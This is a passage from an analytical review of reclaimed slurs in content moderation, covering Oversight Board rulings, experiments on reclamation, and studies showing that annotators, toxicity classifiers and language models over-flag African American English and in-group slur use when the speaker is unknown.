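4. The fourth removed it again after another user reported it as hate speech.
5. The fifth rejected the author's second appeal.

The post came back only because a Meta employee happened to flag it for a more senior review.

Meta's rule banned slurs, which it defined as inherently offensive words used as insulting labels for characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. It made exceptions for quoting hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, and for using slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way". Users had to make their intention clear. The Board decided both exceptions plainly applied. It said a statement of intent is not always necessary and not always enough, but should alert a moderator to a possible exception. It also objected that Meta had removed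 the whole series because of individual pictures.

Meta could not explain the mistakes, because its moderators did not record their reasons. The Board suspected that the guidance was partly to blame, since Meta provided it only in English. The Board also noted that Meta measured how accurately it enforced its hate speech rules overall, but not how accurately it distinguished reclaimed uses of slurs from abusive ones.

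This case was easy because the author was discussing the words, not calling anyone by them, and had stated the purpose in two languages. If three of five reviewers got it wrong, reviewers would probably misjudge banter like Luis's, which comes with no explanation, more often. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but the Oversight Board has dealt with similar ones. In 2022 Meta removed and then restored a photograph of a man with a sign reading "That's Mr [f-word] to you". The photograph had drawn about 37,000 people or visits, according to the Board. In a later ruling, which Gay Sonoma quotes, the Board complained of Meta's "repeated errors" in enforcing the exception for self-referential and empowering uses.

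People whom the Board consulted warned that some audiences may still hear a reclaimed word as a slur, whatever the speaker intends. Meta's lists of slurs vary by market, a combination of country and language. After the Board took the case, Meta removed one of the words from its Arabic list but kept it on its list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not tell whether a market's ban depended on where someone posted a word, where other people read it, or neither.

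### Whether to keep reclaimed slurs out of public

There is some evidence that public in-group use of slurs harms bystanders. *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes three experiments by Dominik Puchała, Michał Bilewicz and Aleksandra Świderska in Poland. In the first, 489 straight adults thought they were testing audio software. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people, and others heard clips containing an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of those who heard the slur that the recording came from a pride parade and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new clips of ordinary homophobic abuse.

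Conservatives and moderates who had heard the "pride" clips found this abuse less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks, and in turn expressed less acceptance of gay people. Liberals showed no significant effect. In a second experiment, 242 conservatives again found later abuse less offensive after hearing the pride clips. In a third, 181 gay participants' moods fell about as much after the pride clips as after the supposedly hostile ones, but their sense of personal power did not fall and their internalised homophobia did not rise.

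The only sign that the slur was reclaimed was what the researchers told listeners about the recording's origin. Because listeners did not know the speakers, the experiments are a poor test of how banter works among friends and a better test of how strangers interpret a public post. Reactions may also differ in countries less hostile to gay people than Poland.

Other experiments seem to show a benefit from reclamation. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that observers rated a slur as less negative when someone reclaimed it than when the person rejected it. The observers also found the person who reclaimed it less likable and less worthy of a job or promotion. These results may be compatible with the Polish ones, because outsiders who find the word less negative, as reclaimers want, may also object less when a bigot uses it.

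Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro think this danger extends to private uses. As Zeman reconstructs their argument, they start from the claim that making derogation seem normal leads to harm. Slurs can make it seem normal in uncontrolled contexts, where some of the audience may hear contempt. But a controlled use can make later uncontrolled ones more likely. In one of their examples, progressive friends repeatedly imitate bigots as a joke and slowly lose their sense that the word is off limits. In another, parents have to say a slur to tell their young son which word to avoid, and he now knows it well enough to use as an insult. They conclude that every use is potentially harmful, and they want speakers to decide each time whether the benefit outweighs the moral harm. They don't propose a total ban.

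Zeman replies that reclamation often aims to normalise a word with a better meaning, so normalisation is not always bad. Normalising a word like "queer" in this way requires strangers to hear it. Anderson and Lepore suggest a stricter test, which is to imagine how a member of the targeted group would react if they overheard the speaker. They offer this as advice about quoting slurs and make an exception for in-group reclamation. If in-group speakers had to follow it too, any member who disliked the word could in effect veto its public use by all the others.

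The Oversight Board gives more weight to the harm done by removing posts. In countries that punish LGBTQ people for expressing themselves, social media may be one of the few places where they can speak, and moderators who ignore the exceptions take that away. The Board accepts that slurs can intimidate and upset people who come across them, but argues that clear signs of an empowering use outweigh this as a reason for removal. On this view, a platform should leave up some posts even though they carry a risk of harm. That position is hard to express with a harmfulness label in preference data, because the label that records the risk also trains the model to avoid similar text.

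Zeman also asks who is entitled to demand restraint. Some Roma people in Romania use a slur as the ordinary name for their own group, partly because they don't speak Romani and had few other words to choose from. Zeman thinks it would be paternalistic for non-Roma to insist that they weigh the drawbacks of the word each time they say who they are. Other Roma might be in a better position to ask this of them. Moreno Zurita has since written that she is uncomfortable calling such uses potentially harmful and doesn't think she has the right to say whether the targeted groups are doing anything wrong.

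## What annotators do when they cannot see who is speaking

Like the strangers who saw Luis's cropped message, annotators usually have to imagine the speaker. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested how this affects the labels given to African American English (AAE). They began with phrases that Spears had described as harmless among AAE speakers. Perspective, the scoring tool from the drag queen study, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". A greeting with the -a form of the n-word scored 90%, compared with 7% for "What's up, bro!"

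Perspective was trained on ratings from crowdworkers who knew nothing about who had written the texts. The researchers wanted to know whether such workers label African American English as toxic too often, and whether models trained on their labels reproduce the error. Their annotators labelled single tweets instead of choosing between two chatbot replies, but both tasks involve judging how bad a text is.

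### Dialect and labels in two datasets

The study used two well-known collections of tweets. Thomas Davidson and others built one in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary. At least three crowdworkers sorted each of its 24,783 tweets into "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others built the second in 2018, and their workers sorted almost 100,000 tweets into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that Founta's workers saw only the text of a tweet, with no profile or earlier conversation. Davidson's team told workers to judge the whole tweet and its context, and not to rely on particular words, but the workers had to infer that context.

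Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from. The model learns which words are more common in areas with more Black or more white residents, then gives each tweet a probability of being African American English (AAE) and a probability of being "white-aligned" English.

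The probability that a text was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in Davidson's data and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in Founta's. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" and −0.06 for "hate speech".

A reclaimed slur accounts for most of the link between AAE and "hateful". The -a form of the n-word and its plural were the strongest predictors of that label in Founta's data, and when the researchers left out tweets containing them, the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05. AAE's correlation with "abusive" rose slightly. No other word changed any result as much, so the milder labels must depend on a wider range of words.

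### What classifiers learned from the labels

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not been trained on. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of non-offensive white-aligned tweets. The one trained on Founta's data wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. It also failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE tweets with those labels.

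A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The Davidson classifier matched the annotators' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Annotators labeled more than three-quarters of the tweets in that dataset "offensive," and AAE tweets more often than others, so a classifier that calls nearly all AAE tweets offensive will usually agree with the annotators. The false-positive rates are also measured against these labels, so if annotators marked harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true false-positive rate would be higher than 46.3%.

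The same pattern appeared in tweets from outside the two datasets. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were about twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive or abusive as white-aligned ones. In another collection, from 4,132 people who had told researchers their race and Twitter names, the classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by white people. The second comparison is especially useful because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's dialect. Mire and colleagues later found a bias against AAE in reward models too.

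### Telling annotators about the author

To test whether missing context was partly to blame, Sap and colleagues ran a *priming* experiment, in which annotators received information meant to influence how they judged a tweet. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five annotations per tweet in each of three conditions, using different workers for each. The 110 control workers saw the tweet introduced with "A Twitter user tweeted". Another 143 also saw a note if an AI system had classified the tweet as African American English. The remaining 81 read that the author was likely to be Black. Everyone answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

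| "Yes" answers for AAE tweets | No information | Dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information reliably lowered the ratings for "anyone". For "you", the fall was statistically significant only in the race condition. The dialect note may have had an effect on people's own reactions that was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

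The gap between the two rows shows how much a label depends on the wording of the question. Without any information about the author, workers thought that 42.5% of the tweets could offend somebody but were offended by only 26.9% themselves. The researchers take this as a sign that people recognise offence as subjective. A worker can also answer the two questions differently for the same tweet without contradiction, because the questions concern different audiences. A developer who asks about "anyone" will therefore collect more labels of "harmful" than one who asks about "you", even from the same annotators. Neither question covers whether the author demeaned anyone, which is what Jeshion means by derogation.

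Workers also agreed more on whether something would offend anyone (a kappa of 0.48) than on whether it offended them personally (0.30). They may share ideas about what offends people in general but differ in what offends them.

Information about the author changed workers' answers about whether a tweet could offend "anyone". This is slightly odd, because a reader whom the tweet could offend still exists after workers learn that the author is probably Black. Perhaps workers took the question to be about reasonable readers, or imagined readers who also knew about the author. In either case, they used a fact about the speaker to predict how an audience would react.

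### Were the new labels better?

Workers read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the -a form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" given as examples of harmless usage. The race condition also included worked examples, one of them a tweet by a Black author that contained the n-word and was marked as not toxic. Workers therefore learned both who was probably speaking and how to take that into account, and the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

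Workers may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. About 75% of the workers were white, and a white worker who has just read that an author is Black may hesitate to call the tweet offensive, whatever it contains. The results fit this explanation, since only an explicit mention of race reliably changed people's reports of their own reactions. But they fit equally well with a more innocent explanation, that workers learned more about the speaker from race than from dialect.

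The information could also be wrong. The researchers inferred an author's likely race from the words in the tweet, and among people who had reported their race, the correlation between a tweet's probability of being AAE and its author being African American was only 0.21. If a white teenager had picked up the -a form from friends or music, the note could describe him as likely to be Black, and an annotator might excuse the word for that reason. Annotators could tick a box if the guess seemed wrong, but they had to judge it from the same tweet.

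Using words to detect dialect also makes the original correlations harder to interpret. The n-word helps the model recognise AAE and also leads annotators to choose harsher labels, so some of the correlation may be due to that word and others like it. The comparison based on self-reported race avoids this problem, and it found a smaller disparity.

Sap and colleagues called the difference in the 56 million tweets a bias on the assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect. They note that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. The assumption is a sensible starting point, because people can be kind or cruel in any dialect. But one group of Twitter users might still swear more than another, and whether friendly swearing counts as toxic is part of the dispute. The false-positive rates avoid this assumption by relying on the annotators'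 labels, which have their own problems. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language technology, points out that papers on AAE use "racial bias" to mean different things.

Even if every tweet's author was Black, a fall in "offensive" labels would not show that the new labels were right. Suppose a Black man writes a tweet in AAE that insults a woman with the b-word. The priming note gives annotators a reason to be lenient, but he doesn't belong to the group that word targets. Checking the new labels would require a better standard, such as judgments from members of the targeted groups who know who is speaking, and the experiment didn't include one.

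The experiment supports a more limited conclusion, that the control workers' labels must have depended partly on what they assumed, or didn't think to ask, about the author and the dialect, since the labels changed while the tweets stayed the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, still cites the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text.

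### The n-word in five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then compared how the classifiers labeled 1.1 million tweets from people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million from people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. All five classifiers put tweets from the AAE group in at least one negative category significantly more often. The only significant exception was the "racism" label in one dataset, which its classifier rarely used for either group.

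This corroboration is useful but not fully independent, because the five datasets include both of the ones Sap's team used and the dialect estimates come from the same model. The study adds a second comparison, limited to tweets that contain the -a form of the n-word. The word appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, so this difference in usage could explain some of the overall gap.

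| Share of tweets given each label | All tweets: AAE | All tweets: white-aligned | With the n-word: AAE | With the n-word: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hate speech" (Davidson's 2017 data) | 4.9% | 1.9% | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| "Offensive" (Davidson's 2017 data) | 17.3% | 6.5% | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| "Hateful" (Founta's data) | 11.1% | 6.1% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| "Abusive" (Founta's data) | 17.8% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |

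Among tweets containing the word, the two classifiers were slightly more likely to give white-aligned tweets the most serious label. That is the right direction if those tweets came more often from outsiders. But the Founta classifier had learned to react to the word almost regardless of who might be using it. It called 91.2% of the AAE tweets hateful, although Davidson and colleagues say that African Americans typically use this form innocuously.

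Choosing annotators carefully didn't prevent the problem. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still called AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. By contrast, 48% of the workers who labelled Founta's data were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues complain that nobody checked whether this affected the results.

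Some researchers had responded to such findings by arguing that the -a form should never count as offensive, because it is common in AAE. Davidson and colleagues accept that moderators should not penalise African Americans for using it. They object that a blanket rule does not settle harder cases, such as a white user who directs the word at a Black user. A moderator would need to know their relationship to judge that, and a rule based only on the word ignores such context, whether it always or never counts the word as offensive.

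### Swearing and grammar

"Dialect bias" could mean that classifiers react to a few taboo words common in AAE, or that they react to the dialect itself. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained newer classifiers on the Davidson and Founta data and replaced the swear words, including the n-word and the b-word, in about 6,000 AAE tweets. After the replacement, the Davidson classifier labeled 64.1% of the tweets offensive, down from 96.2%, and the Founta classifier labeled 5.5% hateful, down from 27.9%. Tweets with distinctively AAE grammar, such as "they be", received much the same labels as the rest.

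Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swearing but found that its size depended on how they replaced the words. Replacing a word doesn't always correct the label either. When Harris's team changed "you my [n-word] bruh" to "you my man bruh", one classifier still labeled it offensive and the other abusive. Resende (2024) tested six other toxicity and sentiment tools in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* and found that most remained biased against AAE after controls for grammar, vocabulary and meaning.

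Large language models now do much of this labelling, and they do seem to react to grammar. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one with AAE features such as "ain't" and the habitual "be". Of 19 models tested in early 2026, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude, 18 were more likely to call the AAE version toxic, by an average of 9 percentage points. The study used only 20 pairs, but because they were matched, differences in content are unlikely to explain the result. Harris's team had compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, so their result doesn't rule out a bias against AAE grammar. The old datasets are therefore not the only source of the problem, and replacing crowdworkers with AI models doesn't remove it.

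### Annotators' beliefs and race

If annotators rely on their own assumptions to guess who is speaking, their guesses should differ. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, looked for such differences in two studies of American crowdworkers. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated posts from a set of 571, with six people per post. The researchers measured attitudes including racist beliefs, using questions about denying racial inequality and resenting racial minorities.

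People who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which would account for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Racist beliefs did not significantly predict how *offensive* people found AAE in either study, although the result in the second was close to significant. They predicted judgments of anti-Black posts much better, and people who scored higher tended to rate those posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.574). Summaries of this work sometimes present the two correlations as if they were equally strong.

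Politics mattered more when the posts contained a reclaimed slur. In the larger set, conservative raters scored AAE posts containing the -a form of the n-word as significantly more racist than other raters did. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people treat any mention of race as racist, which might explain these scores and would be a case of judge dependence. Alternatively, conservative and liberal raters may have pictured different speakers, in which case the difference would come from missing context and only look like judge dependence.

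The researchers expected white annotators to rate AAE as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. This doesn't show that the two groups agree about reclaimed slurs, because the comparison comes from the study with 15 posts, and its AAE posts contained no slurs or swearing. Only 13% of the raters were Black, so the study could also have missed a small difference.

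Other research gives a mixed picture of how much an annotator's identity matters:

- Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited separate groups of African American, LGBTQ and other raters, and found that identity made a significant difference to ratings of comments about those groups.
- *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that outsiders rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.
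- *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed ratings of offensiveness and allowed for the fact that some individuals are stricter than others. No demographic trait then predicted the ratings, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found that some did.

Averages can also hide differences in what people react to. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), white and non-white annotators gave almost identical average scores for hate speech, but their high scores were associated with different features of the text. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found something similar when people labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The n-word was more strongly associated with the labels of nine outsiders (0.29) than with those of three African American speakers of AAE (0.17). These annotators judged anger, joy and other emotions rather than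 harm, but an outsider who reads anger into a friendly tweet may well also call it hostile.

### Correcting the labels or priming the annotators

Developers could try to remove the bias after annotation. Zhou and colleagues tried training methods to stop a classifier from relying on dialect or taboo words, and filters that removed suspiciously easy examples from Founta's data. The resulting classifiers still flagged AAE disproportionately. Changing the labels worked better. The researchers used GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. They offer this only as a proof of concept. The method assumes that the translation preserves any real insult from the original, and it makes white-aligned English the standard for what an AAE speaker meant.

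Priming addresses the problem before labelling begins, but it doesn't always make annotators more lenient. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 60 people talked to a chatbot about their own experiences of immigration, religion or gender before labelling posts about the same subject, while another 44 labelled the posts without this conversation. The posts contained no slurs, and the researchers had designed them to seem reasonable to outsiders but potentially hostile to the people they were about. The average harm rating on a five-point scale was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it. Agreement was close to chance without the conversation (alpha = 0.111) and even lower with it (0.066).

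Sap's workers found less to object to after thinking about the author, whereas these annotators found more after thinking about their own lives. The posts were very different, so the two experiments don't conflict, but a developer can't assume priming will reduce false positives without deciding what annotators should think about.

Munir and colleagues accept that participants might have given higher ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. They think the fall in agreement counts against this, because ratings from people following the same hint should have become more alike. But agreement would also have fallen if only some participants took the hint, because their ratings would have moved away from everyone else's.

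## What members of the targeted groups say when told who is speaking

Sap's team told some annotators that a tweet's author was probably Black, but this was a guess based on the tweet's wording, and most of the annotators were white. In two later studies, researchers asked members of the targeted groups to judge the same post twice, once as if its author belonged to the group and once as if the author did not.

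### One post, two authors

Since the words stay the same, the post's vocabulary or dialect can't explain a difference between an annotator's two verdicts, and neither can the annotator's general strictness. The annotator also doesn't have to work out who wrote the post, which is hard even for people who know the slang. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected sentences containing queer slang from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. They asked 33 volunteers to judge 20 sentences each on whether the sentence was harmful and whether its author belonged to the group in question. The volunteers agreed fairly well with the project's main annotator about harm (0.66, on a measure similar to kappa) but poorly about the author (0.22).

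The two-author design has weaknesses. An annotator who answers both questions about one post may infer that the researchers expect different answers. Some posts also make little sense coming from one of the two authors. One post in the first study contains "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" means the group the slur targets. An outsider could write that only by pretending to be a member, and an annotator might object to the pretence more than to the slur.

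### Six gender-queer annotators

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, used this design to build a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. They started with tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They kept the tweets that seemed to use a slur in a non-derogatory way but that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank, which produced 109 templates such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They filled the blanks with eight words, including "queer", the f-word and several slurs for transgender people.

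Six transgender and non-binary people labelled the sentences "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain", with two people judging each sentence. They judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the author was in the group and 82.4% harmful when the author was an outsider, so the speaker alone changed the judgment on roughly two-thirds of the sentences.

The annotators sometimes objected to in-group authors' use of the slur, and were more likely to when the author applied it to another person or to a group, or used it sarcastically. They never objected when an in-group author used it in a sexual sense or recalled a time someone had used it. They were more tolerant of outsiders who were recalling a use of the slur, quoting, protesting against someone else's use of it, or discussing the word or the group's identity. But they were often unsure about these uses, answering "uncertain" 221 times for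 outsiders and 82 times for in-group authors.

The annotators' instructions probably explain some of the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%. Dorn and colleagues gave them a definition of "harmful" with eleven conditions, nine of which apply only to authors outside the targeted group. These include using a slur pejoratively, attacking a minority and negatively stereotyping one. The other two apply to anyone: causing another person reasonable fear of injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. Read strictly, the definition would not count a gay man's use of the f-slur to insult another gay man as harmful unless he also threatened him or defended homophobia.

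However, the definition can't explain the whole gap. It counts an outsider's slur as harmful only if the use is pejorative or the post meets another condition. The researchers had chosen these sentences because they looked non-derogatory, but the annotators still objected to most of them when the speaker was an outsider. Perhaps they thought an outsider's use of the word was pejorative almost regardless of the rest of the sentence.

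### What changed when language models knew the author

Dorn and colleagues then tested Detoxify, Perspective and three language models on the same sentences. The language models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old. In the first condition, the models received the definition of harm and the post. The second added whether the author was in the in-group, and the third also added four worked examples, each with an explanation of the right answer.

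The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the posts a model flags that the annotators judged harmful. *Recall* is the share of the harmful posts that the model flags. A perfect model would score 1.

| Author and model | Post only | Author stated | Author and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group: GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| In-group: LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
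| In-group: Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Outsider: GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Outsider: LLaMA 2 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Outsider: Mistral | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Given only the post, GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the harmful in-group posts, but only 18% of the in-group posts it flagged were harmful. That is little better than flagging every in-group post, since about 15.5% of them were harmful.

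Telling GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 the author's group helped them judge posts by outsiders, because they caught more of the harmful ones. For posts by in-group authors, it helped only GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that the models were already judging posts as if outsiders had written them, which would explain why it helped them more to learn that an author was an outsider than an insider. They also report in their discussion that F1 fell by an average of 19.8% when models were told that the author was in the in-group, but the scores in the table don't show this drop.

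The worked examples made the biggest difference to in-group posts, though LLaMA 2's precision still reached only 0.40. GPT-3.5 improved on in-group posts but caught only 53% of the harmful outsider posts, down from 80%. The examples seem to have made it more lenient towards everyone, not just in-group authors as intended.

Models had their lowest F1 scores on 464 sentences that both annotators thought implied an in-group author, such as the one with "some of us". The researchers infer that models can't use such clues. They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence, because the recall figures suggest that only about 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful, and precision falls automatically when there are fewer harmful sentences to find.

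The effect of the slur chosen to fill the blank is a better sign of the problem. When a language model was given only the post, the choice of slur accounted for at least 19% of the variation in its scores, compared with no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The slur's share of the variation in model scores fell as the prompts supplied more context.

### Three slurs and three communities

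Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, extended the two-author design to the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They gathered about 12,000 tweets, added examples from existing hate speech datasets, and chose 100 posts for each word, including some that Detoxify rated highly toxic and others that it rated not toxic. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of automated moderation, later reused the labels.

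The annotators came from organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and each chose one word to work on. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many people labelled each word, but its tables imply six for the f-word, six for the n-word and nine for the b-word. For each post, annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group the word targets, and if the author did not. They also said whether the use was derogatory, without assuming anything about the author.

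| | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 57% | 68% | 46% |
| Report if author is in-group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Report if author is an outsider | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Agreement on in-group author (alpha) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement on outsider (alpha) | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators wanted to report more posts from outsiders than from members of the targeted group for all three words. The difference was smallest for the b-word, perhaps because people of every gender use it. The researchers mention restaurants and a lip balm with the word in their names.

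But the annotators disagreed a great deal about *which* posts to report. Agreement across all the questions was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and 0.06 for the n-word. On outsiders' uses of the n-word, agreement was slightly worse than chance. This could happen if some annotators wanted to report nearly every outsider who used the word, while others judged each post by what it said. More information about the speaker's group wouldn't make such annotators agree, because they would be following different rules about outsiders.

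Annotators found it even harder to say whether a use was reclaimed. The researchers asked them to suppose that the post's author belonged to the in-group, and to choose between pride reclamation, insular reclamation and neither. All annotators gave the same answer for only 3–7% of posts, and that answer was nearly always "neither". Even when the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation, agreement on the n-word was no better than chance. Some annotators said they couldn't imagine a reclaimed reading of certain posts.

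In QueerReclaimLex, annotators were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted a slur, but in IYKYK, quoting the n-word made annotators more likely to give the two authors different verdicts. The IYKYK result fits Anderson and Lepore's view that even quoting a slur breaks a prohibition from which the in-group is exempt. However, the f-word and the b-word showed no such pattern, and Chance and colleagues warn that they had too little data for firm conclusions about any of these details.

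### What the annotators said in interviews

The researchers interviewed seven of the annotators about how they had come to understand the word they labelled. The two who had labelled the n-word both said that only in-group members should use it, and that their boundaries around it had changed as they joined new communities and learned more of its history. One of them had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs, such as the f-word, were more common.

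One transgender interviewee who had labelled the f-word didn't personally reclaim it, because they saw it as belonging to cisgender gay men and so considered it an out-group word. The study, however, counted all LGBTQ annotators as in-group for it. Two annotators could agree that insiders may use the word but disagree about whether a trans woman is an insider.

The two interviewees said that people in several countries outside the United States use the b-word more openly to keep women in their place, and that younger speakers are more likely than older ones to reclaim it. One of them described reading several deadpan lines that seemed to be about women of color and concluding that "this could be nothing or hate speech".

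Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement like this is an essential part of how communities interpret reclaimed language, not an error. The interviews support this up to a point, since people with different histories drew different boundaries. But some of the disagreement had simpler causes that a short explanation could have resolved. One tweet said that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator recognised a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, while another thought the tweet was nonsense. Other posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for a cigarette.

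### Which author Perspective's scores fit

Perspective scores posts without information about their authors, so Chance and colleagues tested whether its scores were closer to annotators' judgments when the annotators assumed an in-group author or an outsider. They compared its "identity attack" score, which runs from 0 to 1, with the proportion of annotators who wanted to report the post. The average gap was 0.30 for an assumed in-group author and 0.22 for an assumed outsider. The researchers conclude that Perspective is better calibrated to outsiders' speech.

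Nearly all of that difference comes from the n-word, for which the gap was 0.42 with an in-group author and 0.14 with an outsider. The f-word gaps were nearly the same (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word Perspective was slightly closer to the in-group judgments (0.18 and 0.22). When the researchers used a different measure to compare Perspective with majority votes, it was closer to the outsider judgments for all three words.

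Even for the n-word, Perspective may be unable to tell a hostile outsider from a harmless one, despite the small gap. It gave every post containing the word a score of at least 0.40. The annotators wanted to report 54% of these posts from outsiders but disagreed about which ones, so the proportion who would report a post was probably near the middle for many posts. If the scores and proportions are both near the middle, they will be close together even if the scores don't reflect which posts are worse. The in-group figure is more worrying because it shows that Perspective gave high scores to many posts that few Black annotators would report from a Black author.

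### Why one study found agreement and the other didn't

Dorn's annotators gave the same answer 83% of the time for in-group authors and 69.5% of the time for outsiders. The paper reports kappas of 0.80 and 0.60, which are far above any in IYKYK and look too high. If two annotators each answered "not harmful" 80% of the time, they would agree on at least 64% of posts by chance, and 83% agreement would then give a kappa of no more than about 0.53. The researchers may have used a weighted kappa that counts "harmful" versus "uncertain" as a partial disagreement. The raw percentages are safer to rely on, and they still suggest more agreement than Chance's team found.

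| | QueerReclaimLex | IYKYK |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Chosen because they seemed non-derogatory | A mixture that annotators often called derogatory |
| Question | Is this harmful? | Should a model report this as hate speech? |
| Guidance | Eleven conditions, most of them only for outsiders | Answer from your own experience |
| Annotators per post | Two | Six or nine |
| Sharp disagreements | Removed 88 items | Kept |

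The choice of posts made Dorn's task easier than IYKYK's. Once Dorn's annotators knew the author's group, one answer was right most of the time, whereas IYKYK's annotators also had to separate hostile posts from friendly ones. The definition of harm also gave Dorn's annotators a shared rule about outsiders. Dorn's team then removed 88 items that one annotator had labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful". That is a reasonable way to get clean labels for testing models, but it makes the final dataset understate how much members of the group disagree.

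Chance's team, by contrast, gave annotators no training and told them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community. People with different experiences should give different answers, so the low agreement is partly a result of these instructions.

*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that researchers can reduce by redesigning a task from disagreement that comes from the annotators' identities. Some of the difference between these two studies clearly comes from task design. But a stricter definition can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind, since annotators can apply a researcher's rule they don't accept. That would suit a developer who wants labels to follow a policy, but not one who wants to know what gender-queer people think is harmful.

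### Separating the speaker from the judge

Asking the same person to judge the same words from two different speakers tests whether judgments of harm depend on context. Both studies found evidence that they do. QueerReclaimLex shows a larger effect, but its definition of harm and its choice of posts both tend to enlarge it. IYKYK is the better guide to an ordinary mixture of posts. In that study, the proportion of posts that annotators wanted to report was 15 to 30 percentage points higher when the speaker was an outsider. Unless many annotators were stricter with insiders, this means that most individual answers stayed the same whoever was speaking, as one would expect for clearly hateful posts and for harmless ones, such as a post about cigarettes.

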